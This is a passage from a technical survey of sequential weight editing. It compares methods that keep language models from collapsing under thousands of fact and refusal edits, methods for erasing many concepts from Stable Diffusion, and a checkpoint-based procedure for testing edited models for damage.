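The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, norm-anchor scaling, works like the last column of the table. Before any real editing, the editor makes 1,000 trial edits on the original model and calculates the root mean square length of their values, τ. During the run, the editor solves for each value as usual and then replaces it with

τ v_new / |v_new|

This keeps the value's direction and fixes its length. It takes one extra line of code and almost no extra time.

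In 1,000 separate edits to Llama 3 8B, rescaling values to a fixed length did not weaken AlphaEdit's edits. Efficacy was 98% without rescaling and 99% with it, and it did not change among the quarter of edits whose values rescaling shortened most. The choice of τ also mattered little. Estimates from 4.6 to 6.0 changed the combined score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

Liu and colleagues then applied all 20,877 CounterFact edits and all 19,086 ZsRE edits, one at a time. Their main method combines rescaling with AlphaEdit.

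| Model | Method | CounterFact: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | ZsRE: efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% | 36.1% |
| | AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 22.3% |
| | AlphaEdit, rescaled | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unedited | 12.6% | 15.3% | 86.2% | 34.8% |
| | AlphaEdit | 84.6% | 58.4% | 69.0% | 97.3% |
| | AlphaEdit, rescaled | 90.4% | 55.1% | 73.2% | 96.8% |
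| GPT-J | Unedited | 15.1% | 17.6% | 83.7% | 27.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 62.7% | 54.6% | 54.7% | 86.1% |
| | AlphaEdit, rescaled | 98.7% | 90.7% | 60.8% | 92.1% |

Rescaling made a large difference in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J but a small one in Qwen2.5-7B, where AlphaEdit had not collapsed. Even with rescaling, specificity on CounterFact fell by 29 points in Llama 3 8B, 23 in GPT-J and 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. Edits evidently still change related facts even when the weights are stable. General abilities held up better. In Llama 3 8B, scores on most of the language tasks stayed steady through all 20,877 CounterFact edits, while the other closed-form methods in the test fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits.

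Liu and colleagues report that rescaling raised average success from 51.9% to 89.3%. They averaged efficacy, generalization and specificity over four editors in Llama 3 8B, measuring each editor at the number of edits where it collapsed without rescaling. Rescaling moved the collapse from 400 edits to 1,400 or 1,500 for three of the editors. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at 4,000, lasted to the end of the stream. It was the only one of the four that kept a record of past keys, so a long run of edits probably needs protection against both weight growth and overwriting.

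The effect of edit order is further evidence for the feedback. Liu and colleagues sorted 4,000 edits by the size of the write each needed on the original model. After 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit's combined score was 54.7 when it started with the largest writes and 82.8 when it started with the smallest. With rescaling, the scores were 87.7 for largest first and 84.9 for smallest first. Safety edits that reverse a confident answer may need large writes, so an editor who starts with the most serious items could trigger collapse early. Writing one refusal value, computed once on the original model, would avoid the problem because its length never changes.

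Limiting the size of each change is less reliable than fixing the length of the value. ENCORE, another extension of MEMIT, adds a penalty on the size of the weight change and stops each search for a value early. It reached 92.0% efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B. But on WikiBigEdit, a set of questions about facts that changed in the database Wikidata, ENCORE collapsed after about 25,000 single edits. At 32,541 edits, its efficacy was 4.8%, compared with 76.8% when Liu and colleagues added rescaling. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* also tests four methods that trim or project each change after the editor computes it. These methods delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

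### Damage to the strongest directions

The size of the weights doesn't show which of the model's abilities will suffer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for an answer in the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + σ₃a₃b₃ᵀ + …

The input directions bᵢ are mutually orthogonal, as are the output directions aᵢ, and the singular values σᵢ are ordered from largest to smallest. This is a memory with orthogonal keys, so it has no crosstalk. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values.

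The researchers rebuilt feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 8B from only their strongest components, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on four language tasks. This figure probably overstates how much ability those components hold, because all four are classification tasks, where guessing also earns points.

They then divided the components into ten groups, each with a tenth of the singular values' sum, and applied random changes of equal total size to one group's input directions at a time. Changing the strongest two groups sharply reduced performance, while changing the weakest three had little effect. The strongest groups contain fewer directions, so a change of the same total size alters each direction more, which may explain some of their apparent fragility.

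Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in 20 rounds of 100. Efficacy and general abilities deteriorated quickly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions gradually rotated until nearly orthogonal to the original ones. Growth in the weights would produce this rotation, because once the accumulated updates are much larger than the original matrix, they determine the strongest directions of the sum.

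Performance began to drop at about round 10, but the overall similarity between the old and new dominant parts didn't fall sharply until about round 15. Either a small rotation is enough to hurt performance, or something else started the decline.

Their remedy, REVIVE, filters each change before the editor applies it. If the columns of A and B are the output and input directions to protect, the filtered change is

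(I − AAᵀ) Δ (I − BBᵀ)

AlphaEdit's projection also removes input directions, but it chooses them from sample keys, whereas REVIVE takes them from the weights and also protects output directions. The filter removes part of the write, so the edit no longer returns its target exactly, and it doesn't limit the length of what remains. Even so, MEMIT with REVIVE reached an efficacy of 83% after 10,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100 in Llama 3 8B, where plain MEMIT had collapsed. Zhang and colleagues extended their tests to 20,000 edits.

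### Normalizing with running statistics

UltraEdit and RLEdit control the size of their edits in a different way. Instead of searching for a value, they compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the matrix's output, which shows how the output should move to make the new answer more likely. They join this gradient to the key in one long vector, z, and standardize each entry by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. After a batch of n edits, with N edits so far, the mean m becomes

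m + (n/N) (average of z in the batch − m)

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call this lifelong normalization. UltraEdit turns the standardized gradients into a matrix of intended corrections, V, and computes the write from the batch's keys, H:

Δ = VHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This has the same form as MEMIT's batch write, with the identity matrix in place of C. RLEdit first passes the standardized vectors through a small network, which it trains by reinforcement learning to do well over whole sequences of edits. Because UltraEdit doesn't search for each value, it takes 0.07 seconds per edit in Llama 3 8B, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit.

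Standardizing affects both the size and the direction of the corrections. If the model's gradients grow as the weights change, the running standard deviation also rises and offsets the increase. Subtracting the mean removes any component that all the edits share, so the changes overlap less. Ma and colleagues measured cosines close to zero between successive changes to GPT-J. If 20,000 changes of equal size are orthogonal, they move the weights only about 141 times as far as one change does, compared with 20,000 times as far if they all point the same way.

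The paper proves that each change has a bounded expected size and that changes for unrelated edits become nearly orthogonal, under several assumptions:

- The edits are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The gradients change smoothly with the weights and have limited size, and their covariance stays within fixed bounds.
- The mean and covariance of the gradients drift less and less, at a rate that falls faster than 1/t after t steps.
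- Certain quantities in the formula for the write have finite fourth moments, which excludes very extreme values.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the drift caused by weight changes fades. Ma and colleagues describe a loop in which accurate statistics keep the changes small, which in turn keeps the statistics accurate. But their theorem shows only that the changes stay bounded, not that the drift fades. As evidence that it does, they report that the running estimates settle quickly. That is partly automatic, because each new batch moves the running mean by a smaller fraction, n/N. The theory therefore describes what happens if editing stays stable, but doesn't fully explain why it does.

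Early edits can help later ones under this method because they improve the running statistics. Ma and colleagues found that the second half of an editing sequence went better when the first half had come before it. They used this effect in StableEdit, which extends UltraEdit with 2,000 warm-up edits (20,000 for the longest runs) and also removes correlations between the entries of the gradient. When they used unrelated medical facts for the warm-up in Mistral 7B, scores changed by an average of only 0.43 points. Early edits thus help by calibrating the method, though they still take up room in the layer.

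The table gives results for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, with 100 edits per write.

| Test | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, 20,000 edits | Unedited | 36.8% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| | RLEdit | 91.1% | 89.6% | 41.4% |
| | UltraEdit | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| | StableEdit | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% |
| WikiBigEdit, 500,000 edits | Unedited | 24.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
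| | UltraEdit | 69.0% | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| | StableEdit | 72.4% | 66.9% | 53.8% |

Ma and colleagues also ran StableEdit for 2 million edits on UltraEditBench, another set of questions built from Wikidata. The edit counts in both tests are by far the largest for any method discussed here, but they are not counts of separately stored facts. In both tests, specificity rose well above the unedited model's level, so the edits also improved answers they should have left unchanged. The edits may have taught the model the format of the questions, or which kinds of answer to expect. If so, some of the efficacy also comes from this general learning.

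Without normalization, StableEdit's edits to Mistral 7B had no measurable effect on WikiBigEdit, probably because the method's step size is only suitable for standardized gradients. Efficacy fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which is also the unedited model's score, and the other scores matched the unedited model's just as closely. Ma and colleagues describe the drop as a dramatic collapse, but this ablation shows only that the method needs normalization to work, not that normalization prevents a model from breaking down.

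UltraEdit does much worse in the study by Liu and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B, its efficacy was 77.6% on ZsRE and 60.1% on CounterFact, compared with 93.2% and 98.0% for rescaled AlphaEdit. UltraEdit most likely scored lower on ZsRE than in Ma and colleagues' study because Liu and colleagues made one edit per write, which took 19,086 writes instead of 200. AlphaEdit also did worse on ZsRE with one edit at a time, scoring 22.3% compared with 86.1% in batches of 100. CounterFact may be harder for UltraEdit because its edits probably need larger corrections, and Ma and colleagues did not test UltraEdit on it. Liu and colleagues also report identical ZsRE scores for UltraEdit in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-J, so at least one of those sets is probably wrong.

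This method may work poorly for refusals, which none of these tests used. If most edits push the model toward the same refusal, the running mean will contain that push, and subtracting it could remove much of the intended correction. Results on FEVER, where the model judges claims as true or false, don't rule this out. Its edits share two answers, but these are about equally common, so their pushes largely cancel in the mean.

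### Instability and the storage limit

If a layer fails because its weights grow, preventing the growth should replace the sudden collapse with a slow decline. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* comes close to testing this. Its method computes every key and correction on the original weights, so changes to the matrix can't inflate later targets. If Δ is the total change so far and r is the correction that a new key k needs on the original matrix, the method adds

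(r − Δk) kᵀA⁻¹

where A combines the preserved keys with those of all the edits, including the new one. Subtracting Δk takes account of whatever earlier edits already contribute to the output for k.

Under the paper's limits on weight growth, an editor that doesn't account for past edits can add a change of the same size every time, so the total can grow in proportion to the number of edits, t. With a record of past keys, the largest possible change per edit shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the total grows no faster than log t. Subtracting Δk as well keeps the total below a fixed limit. These limits assume that the keys cover every direction evenly. If a layer has had fewer edits than its keys have entries, a new key can still point in a direction that no earlier edit has used, and the record does little to shrink the resulting change.

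With single CounterFact edits in Qwen3-8B, the decline was indeed slow.

| Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | MMLU | Size of the first edited layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5 | 170 |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5 | 212 |

Keys in this model have 12,288 entries, so 10,000 edits could use up to 81% of the directions in each layer. A steady loss of a few points fits a memory that is filling up. In contrast, MEMIT with only a record of past keys broke down abruptly in the same study at around 6,000 edits, when its weights grew sharply and its scores fell.

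A collapse after 400 or 1,400 edits is therefore poor evidence of a layer's capacity. Rescaled AlphaEdit wrote 20,877 facts into Llama 3 8B, more than the 14,336 arbitrary values that one of the model's matrices can return exactly. The theory allows this because AlphaEdit spreads its edits over five layers and CounterFact only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

The storage limit remains unknown because the stabilized runs ran out of facts while the editor could still add more. Specificity may set a lower limit in practice. At the end of the CounterFact stream in Llama 3 8B, nearly every edit made with rescaled AlphaEdit still worked, but the model assigned the correct answer the higher probability on about 60% of the prompts about neighboring subjects, down from 90% before editing.

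## Removing many concepts from an image model

Image generators can break after far fewer edits than the language models in the previous tests. In one comparison, erasing 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion with a single closed-form weight update left its pictures almost unrelated to their prompts. Concept erasure is still the most developed example of making many safety edits to one model. It removes concepts such as nudity, a living artist's style or a real person's face, and tests have covered up to 1,000 concepts.

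### Redirecting a name to a neutral concept

To erase a concept, the editor chooses a neutral replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or "person" for a celebrity's. The edit changes the cross-attention matrices so that the name's embedding produces the output that the replacement's embedding produced before the edit. That output is the value, so the editor doesn't have to search for one, unlike in MEMIT.

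The best-known formula for this is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write its objective with three terms. Let the columns of K₁ be the embeddings of the concepts to erase, those of K* the embeddings of their replacements, and those of K₀ the embeddings to preserve. The new matrix W′ minimizes

‖W′K₁ − WK*‖² + λ₁‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖² + λ₂‖W′ − W‖²

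The first term redirects the erased concepts, the second protects the preserved ones, and the third limits the total change and guarantees that the formula has an inverse. The solution is

W′ = W(K*K₁ᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + λ₂I)(K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + λ₂I)⁻¹

Subtracting W gives the change to the weights:

Δ = W(K* − K₁)K₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + λ₂I)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's batch write with W(K* − K₁) as the corrections. It uses a chosen list of concepts instead of Wikipedia text and adds a penalty on the size of the change.

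Other safety edits need only a different target. To remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues use the output for an empty prompt as the target. To correct a gender or racial bias in pictures of a profession, they add small amounts of the attributes' embeddings to the profession's embedding, adjusting the amounts until the attributes appear in the right proportions. Editing one profession disturbs others, so they move each finished profession to the list of concepts to preserve.

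The different kinds of edit barely interfered with one another. In the model edited to erase 100 styles, debias 35 professions and moderate nudity, the average deviation from equal gender ratios was 0.27, compared with 0.22 when only the professions were edited and 0.67 before any edit.

### Room in the text embedding

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in most of these tests, each token's embedding has 768 entries. A cross-attention matrix can therefore map at most 768 keys exactly to arbitrary values, about a nineteenth of the limit for a layer of Llama 3 8B. All 16 cross-attention layers receive the same embeddings, so spreading an edit over more layers does not increase the number of keys the model can handle. Embeddings have 1,024 entries in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 2,048 in the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

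Fewer than 768 concepts probably fit, because one concept can need several keys. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the other words in a prompt also carry traces of the concept's name. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. If each concept needed five independent keys, 768 directions would hold about 150 concepts, even with nothing else to preserve.

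Preserved concepts also use up directions, as preserved keys do in a language model. A list of 1,000 or more preserved artists or characters can easily span all 768 directions, so the editor has to accept small changes to their outputs or shorten the list.

### From one artist to 1,000

Gandikota and colleagues took a list of 1,000 artists and erased some from the model while preserving the rest. They scored the edited models on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption. FID measures the statistical distance between the model's pictures and real photographs, so lower is better. LPIPS measures how much a picture differs from the one the original model made with the same prompt and random seed.

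| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the test erased more concepts than the later tests described here. The list of preserved concepts shrinks as the list of erased concepts grows, so the test does not isolate the effect of the number of erasures. At 1,000 erasures, only the general penalty protects the rest of the model.

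Lu and colleagues also erased 100 artists with UCE, but their benchmark had only 100 other artists to retain. The CLIP score fell to 19.17 and FID rose to 77.72, close to the table's results for 500 erasures. If UCE preserved only those 100 artists, the shorter list probably explains most of the difference between the two tests that erased 100 artists. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists and found that preserving at least 500 others almost eliminated changes to artists who were neither erased nor preserved.

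### A separate adapter for each concept

In 2024, Lu and colleagues described existing methods as typically limited to fewer than five concepts at a time. MACE, their method, extended this to 100 by training a separate small change for each concept and then merging the changes:

1. A closed-form write removes traces of the concept from the surrounding words. For "a photo of an airplane", it maps the embeddings of the other words to the outputs they would have had in "a photo of the sky".
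2. For each concept, 50 steps of training fit a LoRA adapter that weakens the model's attention to the name itself. Training concentrates on the later stages of image generation, when a generic face turns into a particular person. This helps to spare other people with the same first name, such as Bill Murray when the target is Bill Clinton.
3. A second closed-form write finds one matrix that gives, for each concept's embeddings, the output that its own adapter would have given. It also includes a penalty for changing preserved outputs.

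How the adapters are merged matters because averaging them makes them interfere with each other. Lu and colleagues tested the parts on 100 celebrities, using a face recognizer to check who appeared in the images.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognized | Retained celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First closed-form write only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With adapters, averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% |
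| With adapters, closed-form merge | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, trained mainly on later stages | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The closed-form merge nearly doubled the share of retained celebrities whom the recognizer could identify, and concentrating on the later stages improved both scores. Lu and colleagues still saw performance decline as the number of concepts rose from 10 to 100, and they warn that this could prevent the method from scaling to thousands.

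### Choosing what to preserve

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returned to a purely closed-form method, using null-space projection as AlphaEdit does. A long list of preserved concepts leaves few free directions, so the editor has to allow changes in some directions that those concepts use, a problem UCE doesn't have.

SPEED therefore selects and extends the list instead of using it whole:

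- It computes the erasure without any protection, measures how far this would move the output for each preserved concept, and keeps only the concepts that move more than average.
- It adds variations of these concepts along a direction to which W hardly responds, so they keep nearly the same meaning but take up only one more direction.
- It requires the outputs for the start-of-text token and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, because every picture depends on them.

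The three additions mattered more than the projection itself. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh with AlphaEdit's formula alone, the average FID for four other artists, measured against the original model's pictures, was 50.4. UCE, which uses an ordinary penalty instead of the projection, did better, with an average of 44.5. With the three additions, the projection's average fell to 29.4.

Li and colleagues also compared methods for removing celebrities in batches of up to 100 while retaining 100 others. FID in this table again measures the distance from the original model's pictures.

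| Method | Celebrities erased | Erased, recognized | Retained, recognized | COCO CLIP score | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 90.2% | 89.7% | 26.53 | – |
| UCE | 10 | 0.2% | 71.2% | 24.07 | 83.8 |
| | 50 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 13.45 | 209.9 |
| | 100 | 0.0% | 20.9% | 13.49 | 185.5 |
| MACE | 10 | 1.6% | 87.7% | 26.36 | 37.3 |
| | 50 | 3.4% | 84.3% | 25.45 | 45.3 |
| | 100 | 4.8% | 80.2% | 24.80 | 50.4 |
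| SPEED | 10 | 1.8% | 89.1% | 26.47 | 30.0 |
| | 50 | 3.5% | 88.5% | 26.46 | 39.2 |
| | 100 | 5.9% | 85.5% | 26.22 | 45.0 |

SPEED erased 100 celebrities in 5 seconds, compared with 29 minutes for MACE, and kept more of the other celebrities recognizable. This takes about a quarter of the 768 available directions, with at most 101 for the 100 retained celebrities and the added variations, and another 100 for erasing 100 names with one key each, so the number of directions was not the limit. UCE broke down with the same number of names, so its failure at 50 reflects the method and its short preserved list more than the capacity of the matrices.

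The retained celebrities were on the list that SPEED protects, so their score doesn't measure the effect on people who were neither erased nor protected. The COCO captions are only a partial check because they describe everyday scenes rather than named people. They are an even weaker check for MACE, which by default uses COCO captions to estimate the general knowledge it should preserve.

Studies differ on which matrices to edit. Li and colleagues edit only the matrices that produce the attention "values", which control the picture's content. They found that also editing the matrices for the attention "keys", which mainly control layout, did more damage without erasing Van Gogh noticeably better. In MACE, however, training both sets gave a better balance than training either alone.

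### Erasing 100 concepts one at a time

Requests to remove a face or a style arrive over time, so Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one after another, with a fixed set of 100 concepts to retain. They did this separately for celebrities, artistic styles, and objects or characters. With earlier methods, unrelated pictures got steadily worse, and some erased names began to produce noise instead of a generic portrait.

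Their explanation starts from the fact that erasing one name with one key changes the matrix by at most a single outer product, Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ. For a prompt with embedding c, βᵢ·c measures how strongly the prompt triggers the edit, and αᵢ is the direction in which the output moves. After N edits, the squared length of the total shift is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (βᵢ·c)(βⱼ·c)(αᵢ·αⱼ)

This sum grows in proportion to N if the output directions are orthogonal, but with N² if the edits push the same way.

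Using "person" as the shared replacement for every celebrity's name makes this worse. Wu and colleagues split c into a part along the embedding of "person" and a remainder. If each edit slightly changes the output for "person", it also shifts the output for every prompt that has a part in that direction, and these shifts add up. The drift can also compound, because each step takes its target from the current weights. Once the output for "person" has moved, the next celebrity's name is redirected to the altered output.

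CEASE, by Wu and colleagues, adds two constraints to SPEED. The first requires each edit to leave the output for the replacement exactly unchanged, which takes up only one more direction. The second sums all past changes, finds their main output directions and removes them from the new change. CEASE applies the second constraint only when it detects that past edits substantially affect the current target.

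The table gives the results after 100 celebrities were removed. A vision-language model was used to name the person in each picture, so these percentages are not comparable with those from the face recognizer.

| Method | Erased, recognized | Retained, recognized | COCO CLIP score | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 | – |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.15 | 241.4 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 | 107.2 |
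| SPEED, past directions removed | 1.5% | 63.7% | 25.54 | 59.7 |
| SPEED, replacement protected | 3.5% | 65.2% | 26.23 | 48.6 |
| CEASE (both constraints) | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 | 46.2 |

Protecting the replacement gave nearly all the benefit. Someone editing a language model to redirect many rules to one refusal could try the same thing by including in the preserved set the key of a request that the model already refuses.

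CEASE's COCO scores after 100 separate edits are almost the same as SPEED's after a single batch of 100 (26.22 and 45.0), so erasing the names one at a time need not worsen the scores much more than erasing them together. The gap between SPEED's own batch and sequential results is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues ran SPEED without the filter that selects preserved concepts, and with a cutoff of 0.1 where Li and colleagues had used 0.0001 for batches of celebrities. The higher cutoff lets edits use directions that matter more to the preserved concepts.

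Results for the other kinds of concept were weaker. After CEASE erased 100 objects and characters, a classifier still recognized 11.8% of the erased ones, down from 80.2%, and 71.0% of the retained ones, down from 78.6%. After it erased 100 styles, the CLIP score fell from 28.3 to 23.4 for erased artists and about half as much, from 28.2 to 25.7, for retained ones. Wu and colleagues report that CEASE lowered COCO FID on styles by 73% relative to the strongest earlier method, which they took to be SPEED, at 188.8. Sculpting Memory, a method based on training, had a lower FID (42.5) than CEASE (50.3), although it damaged the retained styles much more.

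CEASE also did worse in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where SPEED was better at both erasing and retaining celebrities. The judge still recognized 34.2% of the erased celebrities after CEASE and 12.2% after SPEED. It recognized 69.6% of the retained ones after CEASE and 72.0% after SPEED. The two methods' COCO CLIP scores were nearly equal. UCE did not collapse in this model, but it left 47.0% of the erased celebrities recognizable. The longer embeddings alone can't explain such a large change, because 200 names fill only a small part of either space. The different text encoder probably matters more, and settings for one model may not work in another.

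### When measured interference fails to rank methods

Wu and colleagues also tracked interference directly in the weights during the 100 celebrity erasures. For a given embedding, they measured how far the output of each of the 16 attention-value matrices had moved since the start and summed the squared distances. They then subtracted the same sum calculated for the latest edit alone.

With SPEED, this measure rose steadily for unrelated COCO captions, for the replacement "person", and for the erased name "Tom Cruise", where it also jumped during the last few edits. With RECE, an extension of UCE, it went off the graph within ten edits. With CEASE, it stayed lower than with SPEED in all three cases and near zero for "person", as CEASE's first constraint requires.

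UCE does not fit the pattern. Its final interference on "person" was about 1,000 times CEASE's, but on COCO captions and "Tom Cruise" it was slightly below CEASE's, even though UCE's images were far worse. The published graph shows UCE's values multiplied by two, so its curves appear above CEASE's even where the actual values are lower. Wu and colleagues disclose the scaling and conclude that the measure can't rank methods by itself. One likely reason is that UCE also edits the attention-key matrices, which the measure leaves out. The measure also ignores the direction of a shift, and a small shift in a harmful direction can do more damage than a large one in another direction. It is more useful for tracking one method over time than for choosing between methods.

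### Sparse matrices and larger models

Closed-form erasure is weaker in SDXL, whose cross-attention key and value matrices have 340 million weights, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. After Novello and Tonello used UCE to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, a classifier still recognized the style in 86% of pictures, and in 92% when they used SPEED instead. Novello and Tonello suggest that a concept's information is spread over so many redundant weights that changing each one slightly has little effect. Strengthening UCE's erasure term did not help.

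Their method, SPACE, adds a fourth term to UCE's objective, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in W′. The objective can then no longer be solved in one step, so SPACE repeats a short calculation up to 1,000 times. Each round moves the matrix toward a lower error and then shrinks every weight by a fixed amount, setting the smallest to zero. The process takes less than two minutes, leaves 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights at zero, and reduces the storage for the edited matrices from 630 to about 190 megabytes.

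SPACE is especially effective against nudity. The test prompts often don't mention nudity, so editing the key for one word misses many of them. On one set of prompts, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures with nudity fell from 67% to 39% with UCE, to 21% with SPACE at medium strength and to 3% with SPACE at full strength. On prompts that attackers had optimized to bring nudity back, the share fell from 98% to 65% with UCE and to 25% with SPACE at full strength. RECE did better on these prompts, at 18%. It searches for embeddings that restore the erased concept and erases those too, so it stores more keys for each concept.

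The penalty applies to the whole matrix, not just the edit, so SPACE removes much of what the matrix already stored. This may explain both its strong erasure and its side effects. Novello and Tonello erased at most three artists at once, so their results do not show how many concepts a sparse matrix can hold.

### Damage to related concepts

The results for those three artists show how far an erasure can spread. The table gives the share of SDXL's pictures in which a classifier recognized the requested style after SPACE was applied.

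| Erased | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Warhol | Hokusai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Van Gogh | 72% | 88% | 58% | 74% | 100% |
| Van Gogh and Monet | 68% | 74% | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso | 54% | 54% | 30% | 80% | 100% |

Erasing only Van Gogh's style damaged Picasso's style more than Van Gogh's. This counts against Novello and Tonello's claim that SPACE has the best balance between erasure and preservation. The damage did not grow steadily with the number of artists erased, perhaps because they chose the penalty strength separately for each experiment. Hokusai's style was unaffected throughout.

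Li and colleagues found milder damage in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then those two and SpongeBob, and measured how much pictures of other characters changed. With UCE, going from one erasure to three raised the FID from 19.1 to 29.2 for Pikachu and from 27.9 to 38.2 for Hello Kitty. With SPEED, the increases were less than half as large, from 16.8 to 21.4 and from 21.7 to 26.2. The CLIP scores for both characters barely changed, so the pictures still showed the right character but differed in detail.

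Stronger erasure tends to cause more of this damage. RECE had the lowest CLIP scores for Snoopy, but some of its pictures were landscapes with no character. In a test by Li and colleagues, people judged that the erased characters were gone from 98.8% of RECE's pictures and 98.5% of SPEED's. RECE's lower CLIP scores therefore reflected almost no visible improvement in erasure, and RECE changed other characters more.

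### How far the results apply to language models

Some problems of stacked edits are easier to see in image models. A collapsed image model produces noise, whereas a language model can lose facts or refuse harmless requests without any obvious sign. Erasure scores alone are misleading for both kinds of model. UCE reduced recognition of erased celebrities to 0%, as intended, but recognition of the retained celebrities was also 0%. Similarly, a language model that produces repetitive text can pass a test for harmful content.

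Image erasure resembles refusal edits more closely than factual editing does, because it maps many concepts to the same replacement. CEASE's results suggest that a shared target can cause serious damage within 100 edits, even when the keys leave most of the space free.

Cross-attention edits to an image model never change the keys, because the text encoder stays fixed. This is an advantage over language models, where edits to lower layers do change the keys. Someone who still has the image model's original weights and the list of erased names can solve for the whole list again whenever a new request arrives. SPEED takes about 5 seconds to do this for 100 names, while CEASE takes about 13 seconds for a single new request, although the two timings come from different studies. Sequential methods are mainly useful when the original weights or the earlier names are no longer available.

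This advantage may disappear in newer image models. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces cross-attention with a transformer that processes text and image tokens together, so a word's representation changes from layer to layer and depends on the partly generated image. Editing an early layer can then alter the keys of later ones, as in a language model. Li and colleagues adapted SPEED to this model but showed only sample images. Wu and colleagues leave FLUX, another recent model, to future work. The limits found in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore not a reliable guide to how many concepts an editor could erase from these newer models.

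## Testing for damage and deciding when to stop

The number of edits one model can hold before collapsing is a poor predictor of another model's limit. Liu and colleagues, who rescaled values to stop weight growth, also ran the original methods on two models, using the same facts and the same threshold for collapse. MEMIT reached the threshold after 400 edits in Llama 3 8B and 1,600 in GPT-J. AlphaEdit reached it after 4,000 edits in Llama 3 8B and 17,000 in GPT-J. Anyone editing a model therefore has to find its limit by testing that model, with tests that still give meaningful results when it is breaking down.

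### The order of the tests

A cautious procedure has six steps:

1. Run every test on the unedited model, and save its answers as well as its scores.
2. Set a tolerance for each score before making any edits.
3. Save a copy of the matrices that the edits will change.
4. Write a small group of edits.
5. Repeat all the tests, covering the earliest edits as well as the newest.
6. If every score is within its tolerance, save a new copy and return to step 4. At the first breach, restore the last copy and stop.

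The copies take up little space. In Llama 3 8B, the output matrix of one feed-forward block has about 59 million weights, so five edited layers need roughly 0.6 GB at 16-bit precision. If the editing method keeps a record of past keys, that record needs to be copied too. Otherwise, after a restore, the method would keep protecting edits that the model no longer contains.

The size of each group of edits determines how precisely the editor can locate the limit. Liu and colleagues define the collapse point as the first checkpoint at which a combined score falls to 60 or below, so the collapse happens between that checkpoint and the one before. The edit count at the earlier checkpoint is the safer limit to use.

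A trial run should also use the real edits in their real order, because a run that starts with the largest writes can collapse much sooner. A successful batch does not show that sequential editing is safe. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, while batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

The earliest edits need to be retested because new edits can work while old ones disappear. *HiEdit* includes an Edited Retention score, which averages efficacy and generalization over the first edits in the sequence. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to write five batches of 20 facts into Llama 3 8B and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch's success rate started high but fell sharply as they added more batches.

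### Scores that a ruined model can earn

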